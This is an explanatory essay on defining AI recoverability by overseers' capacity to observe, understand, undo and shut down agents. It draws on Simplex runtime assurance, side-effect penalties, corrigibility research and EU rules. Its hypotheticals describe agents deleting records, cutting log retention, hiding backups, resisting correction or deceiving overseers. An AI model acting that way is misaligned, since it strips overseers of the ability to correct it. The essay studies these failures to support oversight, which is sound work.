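# Defining recoverability by the human capacity to correct an AI system

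## What is a recoverable set, and why do general-purpose agents lack one?

Runtime assurance is a method for running a controller that nobody has proved safe. Engineers use it in aircraft, cars, spacecraft and robots. A monitor watches the system and hands control to a trusted fallback before the system leaves the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the fallback can still take over safely. The method works only if the monitor can determine where that set ends.

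General-purpose AI agents, which are language-model programs that carry out long tasks with software tools, have no recoverable set in this sense. This is because nobody knows of a fallback that could take over an arbitrary half-finished task and bring it to a safe end. One proposal is to define the set by what people can do instead, so that an AI system counts as recoverable as long as its human overseers can still observe it, understand it, undo its actions and shut it down. The proposal borrows its structure from control engineering, where a recoverable set has an exact definition.

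### The Simplex architecture

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third shout, an automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was a human, but the scheme works the same way for a neural network because the monitor checks only the aircraft's state and the commands it receives.

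The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits it to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. The architecture has a high-performance controller that engineers cannot verify, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that contains the monitor and the switching rule. At fixed intervals, the module checks whether the unverified controller could take the system into a state from which the fallback cannot recover it. If so, the fallback takes over.

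*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable states are a subset of the admissible ones. If the fallback starts in a recoverable state, every later state is also recoverable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) requires only that every later state be admissible. The two definitions give the same set, provided it includes every state that qualifies, because if the fallback keeps the system admissible forever from one state, it also does so from every state that follows.

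An admissible state, one that breaks no constraint, can still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, so its state is admissible, but it cannot brake in time.

Whether a state is recoverable also depends on which fallback controller takes over. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety in this sense is a property of the system together with its controller, and is undefined without one. The outer limit is the viability kernel, which contains every state from which at least one possible controller could keep the system admissible forever. A particular fallback often covers less than that, and replacing it with a weaker one shrinks the set even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same. A system's recoverable set is therefore defined only relative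 to a specific fallback.

### A car, a wall and a half-second check

Take a car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a fallback that brakes at a constant 5 m/s². A car at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, which here is $400/10 = 40$ metres. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, the recoverable set consists of the states in which

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0.$$

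Hobbs and colleagues derive the same condition for a spacecraft approaching an object. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the boundary is 40 metres from the wall. If worn brakes could slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², the boundary would be 80 metres away. A fallback that swerves into the next lane would need a different formula, and its set would depend on whether another car is in that lane, which the braking formula doesn't include.

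A monitor that waited for $h$ to reach zero would often act too late, because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every half second, in which time the car covers 10 metres at constant speed. If a check at 49 metres lets the car continue, the next check comes at 39 metres, one metre less than the car needs to stop. So the monitor has to switch at any check that finds less than 50 metres of road.

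The untrusted controller may not hold a constant speed, and the worst it could do in that half second is accelerate. At 3 m/s², the car would cover about 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 m/s, from which it needs 46.2 metres to stop, so the switching distance rises to nearly 57 metres. The general rule in Mehmood and colleagues has the same form. The monitor finds the action that would lower $h$ fastest, multiplies that rate by the length of the control period, and switches controllers if $h$ is smaller than the product. In effect, it works with the recoverable set shrunk by the most that can change between checks. It hands control back only when $h$ exceeds a multiple of the same product, so that the system does not switch rapidly back and forth between its two controllers.

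Abdi and colleagues describe a switching rule that needs no formula for the boundary. The module computes which states could result if the untrusted controller ran for one more period and the fallback ran from then on. If any of those states is inadmissible, the module does not let the untrusted controller run for that period.

But margins can reduce performance by making a system intervene unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues report that, while the F-16 system was in development, one pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar problem in self-driving cars, where an earlier design could respond to danger only with a full stop, which made the car overcautious even when its machine-learning software had no fault. A good fallback restores some of the lost performance. Mehmood and colleagues design theirs to move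 the system towards safer states as fast as it can, which narrows the margin and leaves the untrusted controller in charge for longer.

The fallback need not be a stop. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a car could pull over, a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and a swarm of fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot halt in mid-air, could circle on paths that do not cross until a human intervenes. The architecture also does not require engineers to verify the fallback in advance. Its monitor stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked, and carries it out whenever a newly proposed sequence fails the check. This is about as little as anyone has required of a fallback, but it still assumes a model of the system accurate enough to predict where the commands lead, and a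 final condition, such as standing at the roadside, in which the system can remain safely.

### A new version beside an old one

Developers who change their software often have a particular reason to like this arrangement. The safety argument covers the monitor and the fallback and says nothing about the main controller, so a new main controller does not call for a new argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, make the point about learned components, which change too quickly for anyone to certify the whole system again each time. They prove a general form of it that covers language-model planners. Over a run of $T$ steps, the probability of a safety violation is at most

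$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{\alpha}_t + \eta,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ bounds the chance that the actions the monitor approves at step $t$ include an unsafe one, and $\eta$ is the risk left over in the argument that the fallback works. Nothing in the bound refers to the planner. Someone could replace it in the middle of the run, even with a hostile one, and the bound would stand.

The condition on $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is strict because it applies to the whole set of approved actions. If a monitor tests proposals one at a time, passes each unsafe one with probability 5%, and makes independent errors, it will pass at least one of ten unsafe proposals 40% of the time and at least one of fifty 92% of the time. Planners that retry after a rejection will find those errors even without intending to.

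A fairly obvious plan for an AI program is to keep the last version that passed verification as the fallback, run the improved version as the untrusted controller, and switch back at the first sign of trouble. Abdi and colleagues use a similar approach for embedded controllers. When a fault threatens a critical task, the whole computer restarts and reloads its software from read-only memory. Their guarantee assumes that nothing can modify the stored copy while the system runs, that faults do not corrupt the sensor readings, and that the restart is quick enough for critical tasks to still meet their deadlines.

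That last assumption matters most. Reloading restores the program but not the machine it was steering, which must still be in a state the fallback can handle. An older AI program has the same limitation. Its developers also tested it on the kinds of situations it gets itself into, but as a fallback it would inherit situations created by a more capable successor. An older coding agent that takes over a half-finished redesign it could not have planned may well make things worse. "Verified" would therefore have to mean verified to recover from situations its successor created, which passing the ordinary release tests does not establish.

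### What an open-ended agent is missing

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database, merge the duplicates and write to the customers whose details have changed. For the car, two numbers and one line of algebra were enough to define the recoverable set. We can try to do the same for this agent.

The first thing missing is an agreed list of state variables. It would have to include the contents of both databases and the backups, the permissions the agent has changed, the messages it has sent, and arguably what the customers did after reading them. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, try to apply the control-engineering approach to language models. They define the state as everything relevant to future behaviour: the dialogue so far, the model's internal representations,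 the condition of its tools and the outside context. They do not claim absolute formal guarantees, because the monitor cannot be certain of the state and social norms are hard to turn into tests. They also observe that systems built on such models typically lack both certified operating regions and verified fallbacks with formal switching conditions, which are the two ingredients of a recoverable set.

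The dynamics are also missing, and a margin can't be calculated without them. The car's 10 metres came from a bound on how far it could travel in half a second. A single tool call can delete a table or send ten thousand emails, so nobody can usefully bound how much an agent could change before the next check. Even if someone drew a boundary for the database agent, they could not say how far inside it the monitor should switch. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say a quantitative guarantee would require three things: a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model covering all potential future effects that bear on the specification. They are optimistic about building such models and outline ways to do it. Physics supplies most of the model for the car, but a model for the database agent would have to include customers' behaviour.

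Engineers do not agree on what counts as admissible even for vehicles. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime assurance for driving has mostly guarded against collisions and leaving the drivable area. It proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its mission with its remaining budget. The problem is harder for language-model agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that a monitor can check an agent's intent, the validity of its environment and the feasibility of its movements only at different stages of execution, so any single-layer design leaves at least one unchecked.

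Simplex can still be useful outside the laboratory. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for physical machines in open environments because testing and verification before deployment leave a gap there. But the scheme lets the untrusted controller run only while the assumptions behind the safety case hold, and nobody has written those assumptions down for the database agent. Researchers have produced certificates for some tool-using agents within fixed sets of actions. For language-model agents in general, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting Simplex and related safety concepts an open question.

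People usually treat the off switch as the fallback, but it is a poor one because ending a program's activity does not guarantee a safe stop, meaning a halt that leaves the world in an acceptable condition. A car that has braked to a halt can stay that way, but an agent that halts after deleting a company's old records and before writing the new ones leaves the company worse off than if it had finished or never begun.

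Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can bring it "to a halt in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that developers can meet this requirement for agents. A kill switch responds to triggering events that somebody must specify in advance, and an agent that works on its own in unfamiliar situations will often encounter events that nobody specified. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has done something consequential and irreversible. Legislators have also postponed the obligations on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and many agents are not in the high-risk class.

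Rollback works where institutions have built it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that banks can void fraudulent transactions and social media companies can take content down, and proposes extending the practice to agents. It concedes that nobody can undo physical harm done by an agent that operates a robot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility to include reversing an agent's actions as well as stopping them, and makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reverting the effects when necessary. This establishes who should act, but which earlier state they should return to, and whether anyone can still reach it, must be worked out for each task.

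### Judging by what remains reachable

Researchers on side effects instead look directly at what the agent's actions have made unreachable, without relying on a designed fallback. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robotic factory assistant with a slightly wrong objective. If it goes to the wrong place, the designers can correct the objective and little is lost, but if it breaks an expensive machine, even an immediate correction leaves the machine broken. An agent that avoids the second kind of mistake leaves room for correction, whatever the correct objective turns out to be.

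Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns this into a penalty on the agent's reward. Let $s$ be the current state and $s'$ the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Let $R(s,x)$, a number between 0 and 1, measure how easily the agent can get from $s$ to some other state $x$. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

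$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s',x) - R(s,x),\, 0\big).$$

The robot incurs almost no penalty for moving a crate that it can move back, but a large one for wrecking the machine, because it can no longer reach any state that contains a working machine.

Attainable utility preservation, Turner's method, replaces states with tasks. The agent estimates how well it could perform a range of auxiliary tasks, and is penalised when an action changes those estimates compared with doing nothing. The basic penalty is $\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|$, where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value the agent could attain on task $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is inaction. Spilling paint in the factory interferes with the many tasks that need a clean floor, so the agent avoids it without being told to. Turner found that the method produced conservative behaviour in small grid worlds and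 in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Surprisingly, it did so even when the auxiliary tasks were randomly generated and carried no information about what the designers wanted.

Still, both sets of experiments took place in closed worlds, where the programmer has fixed every possible state in advance. A world described by only 300 yes-or-no facts has more states than the observable universe has atoms, and in an open world the list of facts itself keeps growing as the agent creates accounts, files and programs. Estimating $R$ also requires a model of how one state leads to another, which was missing for the database agent. Almost every real action also makes some states permanently unreachable. Once the agent has sent an email, for example, it can never return to a state in which it had not sent it. A measure that weights all states equally cannot distinguish this from a serious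 loss, so someone has to choose the weights, and in doing so largely decides what the measure was supposed to determine. Attainable utility preservation avoids enumerating states because it needs only a sample of tasks, but it is far from clear what a random sample of tasks would be for a company's customer records.

Another problem would remain even with unlimited computing power, because both measures track what the agent can still reach. Suppose the database agent encrypts the only backup and keeps the key. It can still restore the records, so its own abilities have hardly changed and the penalty is small, but the company's staff can no longer restore anything without the agent. An option that the agent preserves helps the staff only if the agent will use it on their behalf after they correct its objective. Turner proves that, in a range of reasonable situations, most objectives give an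 optimal agent reason to avoid deactivation, and he expects such an agent to resist correction. If recovery may have to happen without the agent's help, the measure should track what the staff can do themselves, which makes the human overseers the fallback.

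## What would it mean to define recovery by what overseers can still do?

If a general-purpose agent's only fallback is handing over to people, its recoverable set consists of the states from which those people can put things right. While the car's set depended on its brakes, the database agent's set depends on whether the administrators who would take over know what it has done, can open the backup and can revoke its access.

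A car's brakes work the same way at every check, so an engineer can treat them as fixed and describe only the car's position and speed. But what the administrators can do changes while the agent works, so a description of the state has to include the administrators too. The agent may leave them with ten thousand merged records to review, or with a system that only the agent knows how to operate. One of them may resign in the middle of the job.

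### The definition

We can write the state as $x = (w, a, o)$, where $w$ is the part of the world that the AI can affect, $a$ is the AI, including its memory, permissions and running copies, and $o$ is the condition of the overseers, including what they know and the tools and powers they have. We then choose a class of errors $E$, a time limit $T$ and a probability $p$.

A state is recoverable if, for any error in $E$ that could occur there, the overseers in place can notice, diagnose, stop and repair it within time $T$ with probability at least $p$, and the resulting state is also recoverable.

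The last clause makes the definition refer to itself. To remove the circle, take any set of states $S$ and let $\Phi(S)$ contain the states from which the overseers, whichever error in $E$ occurs, repair it in time and end up inside $S$ with probability at least $p$. The recoverable set is the largest $R$ for which

$$R \subseteq \Phi(R).$$

A largest such set exists because enlarging $S$ can only enlarge $\Phi(S)$, so the union of all sets with this property also has it. Control engineers build the viability kernel the same way.

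This definition is a synthesis with no standard formalism. It takes its recursive structure from runtime assurance and its demands on people from research on human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to the human side of the definition. The least demanding form of effective oversight in its framework is handover, in which people take over when an AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. According to the paper, a safe handover requires people to be sufficiently aware of the situation they are taking over.

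For the database agent, $E$ might contain wrong merges, wrong deletions and wrong emails, with $T$ set to five working days and $p$ to 95%. Since nobody can unsend an email, "repair" has to mean reaching an acceptable condition, perhaps through a second email that corrects the first, and somebody must decide what is acceptable. So the proposal still requires someone to specify admissible states, but it makes that task smaller. A company can probably list the errors it fears and the repair it would accept for each, whereas it could never write a complete model of its customers. However, the guarantee doesn't cover errors that nobody thought to list.

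The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the car, which stays safe forever once it brakes from a recoverable state. Here every repair can fail, so overseers who handle each single error well may still fail when an agent makes many. If errors come one at a time, the overseers repair $n$ of them in a row with a probability of at least $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and a hundred errors, that lower bound is only 37%. To raise it to 99%, $p$ would have to be about 0.9999.

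The word "can" is ambiguous. The recoverable set has to reflect what the people in place would actually do, rather than what a well-rested expert with the right passwords could do, since such an expert could perhaps repair almost anything. An administrator on duty who has the power to stop the agent but would never use it adds nothing to the set.

### What overseers need

Overseers' capacity to correct an AI system has four parts. They can observe the system if they can get an accurate record of what it did and what it changed, early enough to act. They can understand it if the record lets them recognise an error, find the cause and predict what a remedy would do. They can undo its actions if they can restore whatever those actions affected to an acceptable condition without the AI's cooperation. And they can shut it down if they can end all its activity when they choose, including the activity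 of copies and scheduled jobs.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives this list some independent support. It applies a hazard analysis from engineering to AI developers and considers four ways control can fail. The controller may act wrongly on correct feedback, or act wrongly because the feedback is late or corrupted. It may also give the right command, but the command is blocked or arrives without the expected effect. A wrong decision on good feedback is usually a failure of understanding, and bad feedback is a failure of observation. When a command is blocked or doesn't work, the overseers have lost the ability to shut down or to undo, depending on what they commanded.

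Stopping and undoing come in degrees. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that the powers to review and to intervene are inseparable, and distinguishes interventions from an emergency stop. Suppose a driver whose car is parking itself sees a group of small children approaching. She can pause the car until they have passed, steer it herself for a while, or make it turn further from an obstacle than usual. The automatic system can resume after any of these interventions, whereas an emergency stop ends the process. This difference affects whether people intervene at all. Database administrators who can only abort a three-day migration will probably tolerate many small errors before doing so.

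Correcting an AI system depends on the person using the controls as well as the controls themselves, and research on human oversight examines that person closely. Gaube and colleagues require an overseer to understand enough to recognise when to act and to have the causal influence to do so. The organisation must explicitly assign the role and allow time for it, and the overseer's knowledge, skills and motivation must fit the task. These requirements amount to authority, skill, willingness and awareness.

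An administrator on the night shift may lack the authority to interrupt an agent because company policy requires approval from a manager, who is asleep. She may lack the skill to read the migration script. If her bonus depends on finishing by morning, she may be unwilling to stop the agent, and if she is watching forty agents, she may never become aware of the error. Any one of these gaps can keep her from correcting the agent, even if the other three are absent. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe an extreme version, in which a worker's whole job is to approve a decision that the computer has effectively already made.

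### Damage without loss of control, and the reverse

Suppose the agent deletes the live customer database at three in the afternoon. The company has a snapshot from two o'clock, stored where the agent has no write access, and has practised restoring it, which takes two hours. By early evening the administrators have recovered everything except the last hour of changes, which they can re-enter from the payment system. The damage was severe for a few hours, but the state was recoverable throughout because the administrators could still restore the data.

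The clause about the resulting state matters even here, because if restoring the snapshot used up the only copy, the administrators would have repaired this error but be unable to repair the next one. They return to the recoverable set only once they have a new snapshot.

Now suppose that instead of deleting anything, the agent cuts the retention period for the company's activity logs from 90 days to one. This saves some storage, and no customer notices. But staff often discover wrong merges only when someone complains. If the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days, the relevant log still exists at discovery for more than 99.9% of errors under the old setting and fewer than 10% under the new one. The overseers can still stop the agent, but for most errors they can no longer find out what it did. Changing the setting back protects future records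 but doesn't restore those already lost.

Developers who commit to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI keep their documentation on a serious incident for at least five years, under its safety chapter. This documentation is of limited use if the raw logs disappeared the day after the incident, before anyone noticed it.

Overseers can stop understanding a system even when they can still observe all of it. Suppose the agent rewrites the company's working billing program. The new version is faster, passes every test and is open for anyone to read, but no reviewer can follow it. Manheim and Homewood argue that meaningful oversight generally requires knowing how a system's parts interact and how it responds to different kinds of change. The reviewers no longer know this about the billing program, so when it eventually sends out a wrong bill, they will see the error but be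 unable to trace its cause.

Programmers already rely on compiled machine code that they cannot read, but they can read and correct the source code, then compile it again. The billing program has no readable source. On the first day, the company can still return to the old version. A year later, when other programs depend on the new one and nobody remembers the old data format, the company may not be able to afford to. The recoverable set can therefore shrink with no further action by the agent, because people have built on its work.

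A limit on harm would catch the deleted database but miss the other two changes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption by AI can be enough. This fits both of those changes, in which the overseers lost something that neither the agent nor anyone else gained.

### A death under full oversight

Suppose an AI system runs the infusion pumps on a hospital ward and sets one patient's dose ten times too high. A nurse notices the mistake within a minute and stops the pump, but the patient dies. The logs are complete, and engineers find the fault that evening and fix it before the system runs again. The overseers can still do everything they could do the day before.

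How the definition handles this depends on $E$. If $E$ includes fatal overdoses, every state in which the system could cause one was already unrecoverable, because nobody can repair a fatal overdose. The same is true of any ward, car or power station where an AI error could kill someone, so the definition would exclude most uses in which people care about safety. If $E$ leaves out irreparable errors, the ward was recoverable throughout. It would remain so even if the system killed a patient every week through a different fault, as long as the staff noticed, diagnosed, stopped and fixed each fault.

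That is the main objection to the proposal. Irreparable harm can leave oversight intact, and a measure of oversight alone will not include such harm. Existing work on AI incidents tends to measure harm and oversight separately. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) placed twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence covers how hard the harm is to interrupt. The overdose is severe for the patient but has almost no persistence, because the nurse interrupted it within a minute.

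The EU's Code also sets deadlines for reporting harm that apply whether or not anyone lost control of the model. Developers report a death to the EU's AI Office within ten days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to reduce the risk and to rectify the harm "if possible", so it can count as resolved even if nobody can rectify the harm.

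A defender of the proposal can reply that it is meant to supplement limits on harm rather than replace them. The hospital would set a maximum dose for the AI system and separately require that staff remain able to correct the system. The defender is right that neither requirement makes the other redundant. A dose limit would have saved the patient, but it would not address shortened logs or an unreadable program.

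The case for keeping both is even stronger for the largest risks. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. They note that people might remain alive and materially prosperous in that condition. Humanity could therefore reach it without any AI system breaking a rule against killing or injuring people, even as people became less able to correct AI systems at every step.

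But setting limits on harm brings back part of the problem that made the proposal attractive: nobody knows how to specify acceptable outcomes for an open-ended agent. The sensible division is to set limits in advance only for harms that nobody can repair, such as deaths, leaked secrets or an escaped pathogen, and leave the rest to the overseers. This list is much shorter than a full account of what could go wrong, but it isn't always obvious what belongs on it. For example, the database agent might merge two customer records and send a woman's new address to the former husband she is hiding from. The error would look like any other wrong merge, but a correction letter couldn't repair the harm because he would already have her address.

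The two requirements can also conflict. If a surgical robot loses its connection to the log server mid-operation, preserving oversight is a reason to stop, but the patient's safety is a reason to continue. A surgeon standing by could take over and satisfy both requirements, but the hospital would have to arrange that beforehand. If no surgeon is available, the robot should finish the operation, though the hospital should not have let it start without one on standby. So the reply holds, but the criterion is only one part of a safety standard. Someone still has to write the other part and decide which takes priority when they conflict.

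### Whose capacity counts?

The recoverable set also depends on who the overseers are, so the same agent can be recoverable for one overseer and unrecoverable for another at the same time. The company that uses the database agent can restore its own records and revoke the agent's access, but it cannot retrain the underlying model. The model's developer can retrain or withdraw the model, but normally cannot see the company's database. A public authority may have power over both the company and the developer, but may not learn of the error until weeks later.

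Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers that roughly match these groups. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, people review performance over days or weeks, which leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Together the layers can repair errors that none could repair alone, but they have to pass information to one another within $T$. If the company notices a fault on Monday and the developer doesn't learn of it until the following month, they can correct much less together than a list of their powers would suggest.

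Governments have begun to give themselves some of these powers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the AI Office order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep the data and documents it needs for its checks. This gives a public authority the means to observe the systems and, to some extent, to understand them. The AI Office may still be unable to respond to a particular error in time, since its inspections and penalty procedures are not designed for an agent that can cause harm within hours.

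The choice of overseers also affects what counts as an error. The hazard analysis in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists the losses that frontier AI developers and their executives would find unacceptable, including leaked intellectual property, damage to the company's reputation, lost revenue, and loss of human control over its internal infrastructure or code. The list is reasonable for an analysis of a company's own risks, but it would cover the loss of a customer's records only indirectly, for example as a threat to the company's reputation or legal standing. If the company alone chooses $E$, its agent could be fully recoverable while doing things to customers that only the customers would call errors.

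The people affected by a system's decisions are often the first to notice an error, because they receive the wrong bill or the unexplained refusal. But they are not overseers, since they have no authority over the system. One remedy is to connect them to people who do. Manheim and Homewood count the right to appeal an automated decision to a human reviewer as a form of oversight, and under the EU's Code, developers are to make it easier for users and other third parties to report serious incidents. An appeal lets affected people get more errors recognised, though the reviewer still decides whether to act.

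Safeguards of this kind can be weakest where the affected people have the least power. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page forbids users of certain high-risk biometric systems from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A person wrongly matched at a border may have no vote in the country that runs the system.

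Overseers may also be the source of the danger. Suppose a government uses an AI system to find and detain its critics. Officials can see what it does, understand it, reverse its decisions and switch it off at any time, so the system is recoverable under the definition. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that harm through misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, and greater human control does nothing to prevent that. Greater control may even make the harm worse by removing the chance that the system fails to carry out an order.

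Widening the group of overseers helps somewhat. If a court or an independent regulator can also observe the system and stop it, then detaining critics becomes an error that somebody outside the government can correct. It makes sense to spread the power to stop a system more widely than the power to direct it, because a wrong stop is often easier to reverse than a wrong action, though not always, as in the surgical robot example. But each additional body that can stop the system might do so for bad reasons. The widest group also has no further overseers, so protection at that point has to come from laws and political institutions, which the criterion does not supply.

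People can weaken their own ability to correct an AI without meaning any harm. The company's staff could have shortened the log retention themselves to save money. On a larger scale, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that loss of control could result from people deliberately releasing highly agentic AI systems. Because the state includes the overseers, such decisions can move it out of the recoverable set even if the AI has done nothing, and a monitor that checks only the AI's actions would miss them.

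### The official definitions

The best-known official definition concerns the point at which correction has failed. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The word "anyone" includes every possible overseer. Under this wording, the system that detains a government's critics is not out of control, because the government controls it.

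*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its framework for emergency response on the difference between control that is "extremely costly" to regain and control that is "impossible" to regain. It adds that a permanent loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction or catastrophe. The distinction resembles the choice of $T$, because with enough time and money, people might regain control of a system that they could not correct within a week. The quoted definition gives no figure for the cost, so two governments could apply it to the same incident and disagree.

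The Singapore Consensus uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and includes scenarios in which people cede control passively. A path may exist without being clear to anyone, so whether the phrase applies depends partly on what the overseers know. In that respect it is closer to the definition developed here, in which a backup does not help administrators who don't know about it.

The EU's Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this definition, unlike the International AI Safety Report's, does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. If nobody could shut down a model for an afternoon, that might therefore count as loss of control under the Code but not under the report. "Reliably" corresponds to a high $p$, but the Code's description does not mention observing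 the model or undoing what it has done in the world. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

Some definitions of loss of control are far broader. Stix and colleagues cite a US bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which behaviour contrary to the operators' instructions can count as a loss of control. If the company had told its agent never to delete the customer database, the deletion would qualify, even though the administrators had restored everything by the evening. Stix and colleagues worry that without a workable definition, people will raise the alarm over lesser events and become sceptical about a real loss of control.

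Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to listing all four capacities, though it is about human oversight and never uses the phrase "loss of control". Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, bring the system to a safe halt, and keep in mind the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

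This differs from a recoverable set in several ways. An output is easy to reverse when it is a recommendation that nobody has followed yet, and much harder when it is an email or a payment. The article sets no time limit or required success rate, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it treats human oversight as a means of reducing harm, as do Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how much harm it prevents. Under the proposal, overseers would have to keep their capacity to correct the system even when no particular harm is foreseen. A company that shortened its logs could argue that it had not increased any risk the article names, and for a billing system it might well be right.

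Under the European Union's amended timetable, the postponed article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

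## How does this definition connect runtime assurance with corrigibility?

Engineers who build a Simplex system can usually put the fallback where the untrusted controller cannot reach it. When the fallback is human correction, an AI agent that works alongside its overseers might interfere by deleting their logs, locking them out of an account or persuading them that nothing is wrong. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends partly on how the AI behaves towards the people who would correct it, which corrigibility research studies.

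### What a corrigible agent does

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They set four minimum conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
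4. It keeps the programmers able to correct it and shut it down, even while it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. Any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

The fourth condition is close to the proposal in the previous section, but it is a duty of the AI, while the recoverable set is a set of states. It is also narrower, because it protects people's ability to correct the AI but does not cover repairing what the AI has done. A database agent that deleted the customer records and every backup, then accepted retraining without protest, would meet all four conditions even though the state it left behind was unrecoverable.

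Soares and colleagues argue that an agent needs such conditions because almost any goal gives it a reason to resist correction. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes numerically. If its programmers replace $U$ with another function, the agent will stop working towards high scores on $U$, so the replacement scores badly on $U$. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent the replacement, even if it knows that the programmers intended the other function all along. Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception would not remove this incentive, because the agent would still gain from finding a way to influence the programmers that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover.

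Paul Christiano uses the word more broadly in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes, keep him informed about what they are doing, and leave him in effective control of his resources. Such a system has to actively keep people informed, so the agent that shortened the log retention period would fail by not mentioning the change, even if it never lied.

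Christiano also argues that corrigibility tends to sustain itself. An agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still know that the overseer wants it to understand them better, so it will help improve its approximation and will build successors that are closer to what the overseer wants. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam, because a whole neighbourhood of imperfect starting points leads to acceptable results. Control engineers look for the same property in a recoverable set.

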